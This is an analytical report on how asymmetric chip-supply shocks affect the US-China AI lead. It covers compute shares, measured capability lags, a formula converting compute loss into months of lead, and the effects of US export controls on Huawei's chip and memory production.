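# Asymmetric Supply Shocks and the Order of AI Leadership

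## What an asymmetric disruption is and how an AI lead is measured

The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in artificial intelligence, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Developers in both countries train and run their models on specialised chips, which are supplied through factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere. Export controls (government rules that ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them), embargoes, wars and accidents can interrupt that supply. The effect of an interruption on the two countries' ranking depends on how much of the loss each one bears.

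Suppose the world's new AI chips in a given year add up to 100 units of processing capacity, or compute. The United States gets 72 units, China gets 10 and everyone else gets 18, which is close to the real division. If an earthquake halves everyone's supply, the United States gets 36 units and China gets 5. AI progress slows everywhere, but American developers still receive about seven times as much new compute as Chinese developers. If an embargo instead halves only China's supply, China gets 5 units while the United States still gets 72, and the American advantage doubles to more than fourteen to one. The embargo reduces the world's new compute by only 5%, or not at all if the sellers pass the withheld chips to American buyers.

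The earthquake in this example is a common shock, which cuts all actors' inputs by about the same proportion. The embargo is an asymmetric disruption, which cuts one actor's inputs by a larger proportion than a rival's. Whether a disruption is asymmetric doesn't depend on intent. A fire at a Taiwanese factory would be a common shock if both countries got the same share of their chips from it, and an asymmetric disruption if either had a second supplier. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, which doubled in the example.

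### Where a cut can fall

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips with specialised software, then pay other firms to manufacture them. American firms hold about 85% of the market for chip designs and design software, and Chinese firms hold about 5%, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, is one of the Chinese designers.

A factory then turns the design into a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. It prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment. The factory nearly always belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which by MacroPolo's count makes 90% of advanced chips.

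The die needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate this market, followed by the American firm Micron. The last major step, advanced packaging, joins the logic dies and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC also does this, using a process that Epoch AI tracks under its trade name, CoWoS. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) reported from Taipei that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

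No step in the AI chip supply chain can replace another. A finished logic die is useless for AI without memory, so a shortage of HBM alone can hold back a country that has plenty of dies. The supply chain also has little slack to absorb a loss. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes it as under growing strain, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

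A step in the AI supply chain often takes place in one country but is controlled by a firm from another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded each country's position twice, once by where firms have their headquarters and once by where production happens. Swiss firms hold nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link by itself gives a government control. Both can still provide leverage. The US government can forbid the sale to China of an Nvidia chip made entirely in factories outside the United States, because the designer is American and so are many of the machines used to make it. China's strongest leverage is further upstream, in minerals such as gallium and the rare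 earths.

### Share of compute

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip that went on sale in 2022. A chip with twice that rated performance counts as two. China, for example, has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because export controls leave it with weaker chips. The conversion relies on manufacturers' ratings, however, and Huawei's chips may perform below theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

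The 5%, 10% and 15% figures cited for China's share of world compute all come from Epoch AI. They differ because they cover different things.

| China's share | US share | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5%, end of 2025 | Over 70% for the five largest US cloud and internet companies alone | Leading AI chips by owner, including Huawei chips | Smuggled chips; compute that Chinese firms rent abroad |
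| About 10%, since 2022 | 72% | AI chips by the country where they ended up, from customs records plus domestic production | Who owns or uses the chips once they arrive |
| 15%, May 2025 | About 75% | Performance of known GPU clusters, by country | Every cluster the researchers had not found |

Smuggling could explain most of the gap between the first two figures. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies about 20 million H100e worldwide, of which Chinese owners hold a little over 1 million. Its median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. The periods also differ, because the customs series extends into 2026.

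The 15% figure is the weakest of the three as a guide to late 2026. It is the oldest, published by Epoch AI more than a year before its customs estimate, and the cluster data behind it cover only about 10 to 20% of world cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous website that reproduces them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems. That would suggest a share above 15%, but the sample also misses most of the capacity outside China, and China's share by ownership has been falling. By 何's account of the customs data, the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

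Customs records can also understate a country's chip imports. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) explains that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes about a tenth, so it should import the remaining 15%. But its official chip imports were only $40 billion in 2023, about 3% of the world total, because most chips enter the country inside servers, phones and other finished goods. Estimates of compute based on trade therefore have to count servers as well as loose chips.

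The American advantage is about five to one by known clusters, seven to one by location and at least fourteen to one by legal ownership. The ratio by location is the most useful for a supply shock because it includes chips that reached China by any route detectable in the records. A separate calculation in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, gives a similar ratio. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls more tightly.

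National totals don't show how the chips are distributed. The United States and China each divide theirs among many companies and uses, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the frontier depends on the compute concentrated in a single project. By that reasoning, China could close part of the gap by pooling its chips. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, Epoch AI estimates.

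Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer's algorithms need half as much computation as a rival's for the same result, its 100,000 H100e provide the same effective compute as the rival's 200,000. A chip embargo reduces a developer's compute but not its algorithmic efficiency, at least at first.

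### Share of use and revenue

A country can also lead by having the most customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. China does far better by downloads, because its developers' open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, made up about 41% of worldwide downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The download figure comes from 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese technology outlet, which also found OpenAI's ChatGPT still far ahead among consumers worldwide.

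Downloads bring in little money, which is one reason the two figures can differ so much. They also make the reach of a country's models less dependent on its own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American hardware helps Chinese models spread. If an embargo cut China's chip supply, a Brazilian company running a Chinese model on rented Nvidia chips would notice no immediate effect, but it would be affected later if the next Chinese model was delayed or never came. Share of use therefore reflects a supply shock slowly and indirectly.

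### The lag of the best models

Time is the measure closest to what most people mean by leadership. The lead is the number of months until the follower reaches the leader's current capability. To estimate it, researchers score American and Chinese models on the same tests and measure the lag, which is the number of months between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model reaching the same score.

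Epoch AI measures AI capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. It estimated that since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the United States and China.

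The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse on them than DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested.

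Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, which makes its score overstate what it can do elsewhere. The lag also varies by skill. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

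Kimi K3 also led to different estimates of the overall gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute took the model as proof that China had caught up, while Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* estimated the gap at a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed six months, with a minimum of four. The government cyber results and the gap between public and secret test results both support the longer estimate.

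Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that Chinese models were around 3% behind, the lowest figure on record. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence had called June's 6% gap a record low, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But Stanford's AI Index had already published a gap of 2.7% in April, as Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported. These figures cannot all belong to one series, and converting any of them into months requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving.

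Epoch AI's index shows that the lag between open and closed models depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the frontier rising about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months to cover. The measured lag was only four months, which implies that the frontier has lately been rising at about 24 points a year. The lag measured in months can therefore shrink while the gap in capability stays the same or even grows. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

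On November 27, 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is the newest estimate and among the highest. The article named export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) as the pressures on Chinese developers. Nine months is the top of a possible range, so it does not contradict the averages. The evidence puts the lag in late 2026 at roughly four to nine months, and the best-documented values are Epoch AI's four and CAISI's eight.

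A measured lag is how long Chinese developers took to match an American model that is already old, using chips they bought a year or more ago. An embargo that began tomorrow would lengthen the time Chinese developers need to reach the capability American models have today. The lead would therefore grow immediately, but the lag on every index would be the same the day after.

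## How a supply cut becomes months of lead

The number of months an embargo adds to the lead depends on how much compute the follower loses and how fast compute is growing. Suppose the leader has 8 million H100e and the follower has 1 million, their algorithms are equally good, and both double their compute every seven months. The follower needs three doublings to reach the leader's present amount, so the lead is 21 months. If the follower permanently loses half its compute, it needs four doublings, and the lead becomes 28 months. Halving the follower's compute always adds one doubling time to the lead.

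Logarithms extend this to any ratio. Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. Let both sides' effective compute grow at the same rate g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. After L years, the follower has e^(gL) times as much effective compute as today. It reaches the leader's present level when that factor equals R, so

L = ln(R) / g

Suppose a shock then permanently divides the follower's compute by k. The ratio rises from R to kR, and because ln(kR) = ln(R) + ln(k), the lead grows by

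ln(k) / g

The original ratio cancels out, so a halving adds the same number of months to a lead whether it is short or long. The derivation assumes that two developers with the same effective compute have equally capable models, which is only roughly true.

### How fast effective compute grows

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Josh You's more recent *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If new supply keeps growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too.

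Estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates about threefold from the falling prices of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites both estimates alongside a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The calculations here use threefold.

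| What grows | Growth per year | Months added by halving the follower's compute | Lead predicted by a compute ratio of 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, at the pace of new supply | 2.5-fold | 9.1 | 26 months |
| Compute only, at the pace since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 | 20 months |
| Compute at 2.5-fold, algorithms at threefold | 7.5-fold | 4.1 | 12 months |
| Compute at 3.3-fold, algorithms at threefold | About tenfold | 3.6 | 10 months |

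The ratio of 7.2 is the American advantage when chips are counted by location. Faster growth turns the same ratio into a shorter lead, because the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner. The compute-only rows overstate the lead because they assume that algorithms have stopped improving. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives nearly the same range, from 12 months at tenfold annual growth to 23 months at 3.3-fold.

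The examples below assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is a reasonable middle value. Countries' effective compute may now be growing more slowly, at the 7.5-fold rate in the table, but that of the leading labs is growing faster. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and threefold algorithmic progress brings the growth in its effective compute to twelvefold a year.

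### Why the measured lag is shorter

The formula predicts a lead of about 10 months, but the measured lag has averaged seven, and recent estimates run from four to nine. At tenfold annual growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 3.8. Chinese developers are doing about as well as the formula would predict if they had nearly twice their compute. Some have more compute than the national figure shows because they rent chips abroad, but the larger reasons are probably that knowledge spreads and that both countries divide their chips among many projects.

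Matching a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the models that used the least training compute to reach each capability level. It estimates that after a capability first appears, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of about 60 a year, or by half every two months. If the follower's compute also grows 3.3-fold a year, a leader with 7.2 times the follower's compute is only 4.5 months ahead, and halving the follower's compute adds 1.6 months instead of 3.6.

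The 60-fold figure is uncertain. It rests on subjective weights for the different capability levels, and some of the apparent efficiency may come from copying, since a developer that uses distillation benefits from computation its rival paid for. Still, the estimate fits the measured lag better than the basic formula does. A permanent halving of China's compute would probably add between one and a half and four months to the American lead. Catch-up progress helps a follower only with capabilities that someone else has already reached, so it can keep China close behind the United States but cannot put it in front.

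The lead also depends on how each country divides its chips among projects. AI Futures Project assumed a fivefold American advantage but expected China to be only three to six months behind. At the time, OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, which would match or exceed OpenAI's share without any additional chips.

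Pooling could therefore hide the effect of an embargo for some time. A country with 10% of the world's compute, whose best lab uses 1%, could lose half its chips and still give that lab three times as many as before. But it could pool its chips only once, and doing so would leave every other AI user in the country with fewer.

### New supply and installed compute

Few shocks permanently remove a fixed fraction of a country's compute. An embargo, for example, stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running. Suppose a follower has 1 million H100e and would normally have 3.3 million a year from now. An embargo that halves its new supply reduces the year's additions from 2.3 million to 1.15 million, so the follower ends the year with 2.15 million, or 65% of what it would have had. That fraction keeps falling toward 50% as the old chips become a smaller part of the total. If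 c is the share of new supply lost and h is the growth rate of compute alone, the follower has 1 − c(1 − e^(−ht)) of its normal compute after t years.

A loss of installed compute has the opposite pattern. A war could destroy data centres, or a foreign cloud company could cut off a customer overnight. If the same follower loses half its installed chips but its deliveries continue, its stock falls to 0.5 million at once. A year later it has 2.8 million, or 85% of what it would have had without the loss, because most of those chips arrived afterwards.

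| Months after the shock | Months added to the lag if half of new supply is lost for good | Months added to the lag if half of installed compute is lost once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 24 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

These figures describe the lag, but the lead grows as soon as supply is cut. With a starting ratio of 7.2, halving the follower's new supply raises the lead from 10.3 to 12.6 months, because the follower will receive chips more slowly and take longer to reach the leader's present level.

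Even the slow start in the table is too fast, because the table counts chips as useful on the day they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were operating only 16 million if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. According to Stanford HAI, the largest training runs then take more than 100 days. An embargo could therefore take half a year or more to affect publicly available models.

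Developers can postpone the effect further by moving chips from other work to research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users. A lab with the same division could lose half its compute and still do as much research, but only by shutting down its products. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that, for this reason, export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than individual training runs. A strong new model from an embargoed country is therefore weak evidence that the embargo has failed.

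The effect of a temporary cut depends on the delivery schedule after it ends. If deliveries to the follower stop completely for six months, it still has 1 million H100e at the end instead of 1.8 million, and the lag is three months longer. If suppliers then return to their original schedule, the missing 0.8 million become a smaller share of the follower's compute as it grows, and a year later they account for less than one month of lag. But if suppliers resume where they left off, so that every later delivery comes six months late, the extra three months remain. Under a permanent and complete embargo, the follower's compute stops growing, and every month adds about half a month to the lag for as long as algorithms keep improving at the old pace.

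### Which side loses compute

A shock to the leader also delays the frontier, the best capability any developer has reached. If the leader's compute falls permanently by a factor k, the frontier reaches every later level ln(k)/g years late. The table applies this to a starting ratio of 7.2, or a lead of 10.3 months. All losses are permanent, and growth afterwards continues at tenfold a year.

| Shock | Lead afterwards | Delay to the frontier |
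|---|---|---|
| Follower loses half | 13.9 months | None |
| Leader loses half | 6.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Leader loses 90% | The former follower leads by 1.7 months | 10.3 months |
| Both lose half | 10.3 months | 3.6 months |
| Leader loses a quarter, follower loses half | 12.4 months | 1.5 months |
| Leader loses half, follower loses a quarter | 8.2 months | 3.6 months |

A shock to the follower alone does not change which of the top two countries leads. It also does not slow the frontier, and may speed it up slightly. In the earlier embargo example, the five withheld units could raise the American supply from 72 to 77. If that increase lasted, it would eventually bring the frontier forward by about ten days. The follower might also drop behind a third country.

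A supply shock to the leader alone narrows the lead and slows the frontier, but it rarely changes who is first. If the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China, as the chip count suggests, it would have to lose more than 86% of its compute, with China losing none, before China took the lead. The measured lag of seven months implies a ratio of 3.8. If the lag is a better guide than the chip count, a loss of 74% would be enough.

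When a new power takes first place, the frontier falls back by at least the whole former lead, because the world's best AI is now the new leader's, and the new leader is where the old leader was 10.3 months ago. With two powers, then, no supply cut can replace the leader without slowing the frontier. A shock reorders AI powers "instead of" slowing AI only when it widens the lead, changes the order below first place, or reverses a lead so short that losing it slows the frontier very little.

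Leads that short exist between companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably had at least 1 million. That ratio amounts to a lead of less than three months, so a failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers could have made Anthropic the leader without delaying the frontier much. When the ratio is this small, compute may not decide which company leads. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

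If both sides lose the same proportion, their order stays the same and only the frontier is set back. The lead in months also stays the same as long as growth returns to its old rate. If the common shock slows growth permanently, the lead gets longer even though neither side has gained on the other. At fivefold growth instead of tenfold, a ratio of 7.2 is a lead of 14.7 months, because the follower needs more time to close the same gap.

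When both sides lose unequal amounts, the shock usually both slows the frontier and changes the lead. A halt in Taiwanese chipmaking would be an example. The lead widens if the follower loses a larger proportion of its chips, even when the leader loses far more chips. In the table's fifth row, the leader loses 1.8 million of its 7.2 million H100e, the follower loses 0.5 million of its 1 million, and the lead grows by two months.

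### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only if both sides grow at the same rate, and often they don't. Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The American share of new compute has also risen, according to 何, so the national ratio is probably rising too. If the leader grows tenfold a year and the follower eightfold, a ratio of 7.2 today gives a lead of 11.4 months, which grows to 12.7 months a year later with no new shock. Growth may also speed up for everyone if AI takes over more of AI research, in which case g would no longer be constant.

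Much of a country's compute never contributes to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. A government that can direct chips toward research could absorb a shock by cutting such uses first. But serving customers earns money for the next chips, so a lab that stops doing so for long may damage its later growth.

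Something other than chips may also limit a country's progress. TIME reports that chips are the limit for China, but that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010 and that its ready access to energy could be critical once it has enough chips. American developers are less competitive on energy. If they lack the electricity to run more chips, those that an embargo diverts to them will do little to advance the frontier. Training data could become another limit. Stanford HAI cites projections that developers will exhaust the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. A country that has run out of data loses less from a cut in chips than the formula predicts.

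H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip calculates, but some tasks depend more on memory and on the connections between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A cut in high-bandwidth memory could therefore harm a country's AI services more than its loss in H100-equivalents suggests.

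Knowledge also flows from the follower to the leader. Stanford HAI reports that China publishes more AI research than any other country and produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. If an embargo reduced that research, American developers would have fewer ideas to borrow. That could slow the frontier a little, though nobody has measured by how much.

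## What US chip controls deny China

US export controls are a deliberate supply shock aimed at one country. The ban on AI chips reduced China's imports as soon as it took effect. The bans on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory work over years by limiting how many replacement chips Chinese factories can make and how powerful those chips are. Without these two bans, Chinese factories could gradually replace the lost imports, and the US would gradually lose the months that the chip ban added to its lead.

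### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The current controls began with chipmaking tools in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The aim was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The October rules also restricted chipmaking tools, and Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar limits. The United States expanded its controls in 2023 and 2024, and they also prohibit Americans from supporting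 advanced Chinese chip factories, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

The controls also bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. Huawei used a shell company to get around this rule, and by McGuire's count TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

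The memory ban followed in December 2024. It covered HBM and some of the tools for making it, and came with 140 additions to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. CXMT, China's main memory maker, stayed off the list after Japanese lobbying on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Chinese firms bought six million HBM stacks from Samsung during the nine months in which Washington signalled the ban, and seven million more in the month between its announcement and its start. That was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, so it delayed much of the ban's effect by more than a year.

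The tool controls have gaps too. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that servicing keeps restricted machines running. Dutch and Japanese companies may still sell China older lithography machines. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways foundries can accept advanced designs from unapproved customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

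SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest circuits in several passes with older ones, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

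Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces, so its output is a good guide to how far China can replace imports. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the memory supply, because each Ascend model uses memory from a different source. The last column below shows Epoch AI's unit estimates multiplied by each chip's rated performance, which is about half that of an H100 for the Ascend 950 models and three quarters for the older 910C.

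| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's own calculation. About two fifths of that compute depends on foreign memory, and only a seventh uses Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

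Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has less rated computing power than its predecessor, the 910C. Its two logic dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC produces too many faulty large dies. Defects are spread evenly across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. A process that yields 70% working dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre AI die.

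Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, the equivalent of 23 million H100s. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei will make, each with 6.6 times the rated performance on average, so Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much compute. Huawei's compute output will be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

Huawei's performance ratings probably overstate how well its chips train models. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, well below its rating. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. But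 TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia only to serve users, with no current plan to train on them. That order alone would take half of the 950DTs in the table.

For serving users, H100-equivalents may understate what Huawei offers. A model reads its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, although the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic.

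### Why more memory won't close the gap

Epoch AI estimated what Huawei could produce after 2026 with Chinese HBM alone. It used forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus all the HBM from a smaller maker, XMC. It also assumed that each wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip.

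On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei's share is around 1% through 2028, though by the table above it is closer to 0.5% in 2026. Epoch AI treats the wafer forecasts as rates reached only at the end of each year. Together with the five-month delay, this assumption reduces the 2026 figure by a factor of four.

Huawei could exceed 1% without foreign memory, because that figure leaves out chips such as the 950PR that don't use HBM. Including them would raise the 2026 share to about 2% if their memory is Chinese. Huawei's roadmap to 2029 shows no further chips of this kind, but a severe shortage could lead the company to add some.

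HBM will become less of a constraint as Chinese production grows, but the weakness of Huawei's chips will then matter more. Epoch AI splits the compute gap into two factors:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable HBM, as a multiple of Huawei's Chinese supply | 73 | 11 |
| Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory, as a multiple of Huawei's | 2.7 | 9 |
| Nvidia's total compute output, as a multiple of Huawei's | About 200 | About 100 |

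The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its size, but the compute gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its Chinese supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. So after 2028, the tool controls will probably hold Huawei back more than the memory ban does.

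Huawei's published plans don't remove this problem. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei intends to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of logic, but its AI chips made this way are due only in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers. Huawei can also link many weak chips into one system. Its next system joins 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72, but data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared and possibly congested links. Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, but Somala and Bye still thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

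Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. But that would be 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now, so the controls delay large-scale Chinese production without preventing it.

### Higher and lower estimates

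McGuire's forecast from December 2025 gives similar shares. In the median case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and produces under 3% as much compute as Nvidia, and that share falls to 1% in 2027. In the high case, it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and its share falls from 4% to 2%. The high case assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the US government's estimate. Epoch AI now gives the same figure for 2025, and SemiAnalysis gave 805,000. The US government therefore seems to have badly underestimated Huawei's production, but Nvidia's output is so much larger that the correction hardly changes the shares.

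SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese chipmaking. SMIC uses a fairly small part of its capacity for Ascend dies, because phone processors are easier to make and better business, and it could shift capacity to AI chips quickly. If so, logic dies aren't the immediate limit, but they would still need memory. AI Frontiers estimates a larger memory supply than Epoch AI does, with enough Chinese HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips of H100 performance across all Chinese designers, but calls the figure highly uncertain. Even if it is right, it amounts to less than 3% of Nvidia's output.

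### Scarcity inside China

Chinese executives describe the shortage in similar terms. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek again named computing power as a constraint in a December 2025 technical paper. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that the lack of chips could slow AI adoption by limiting services or raising their cost. Companies' actions support these complaints. DeepSeek restricted access to its R1 model when demand surged, and Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

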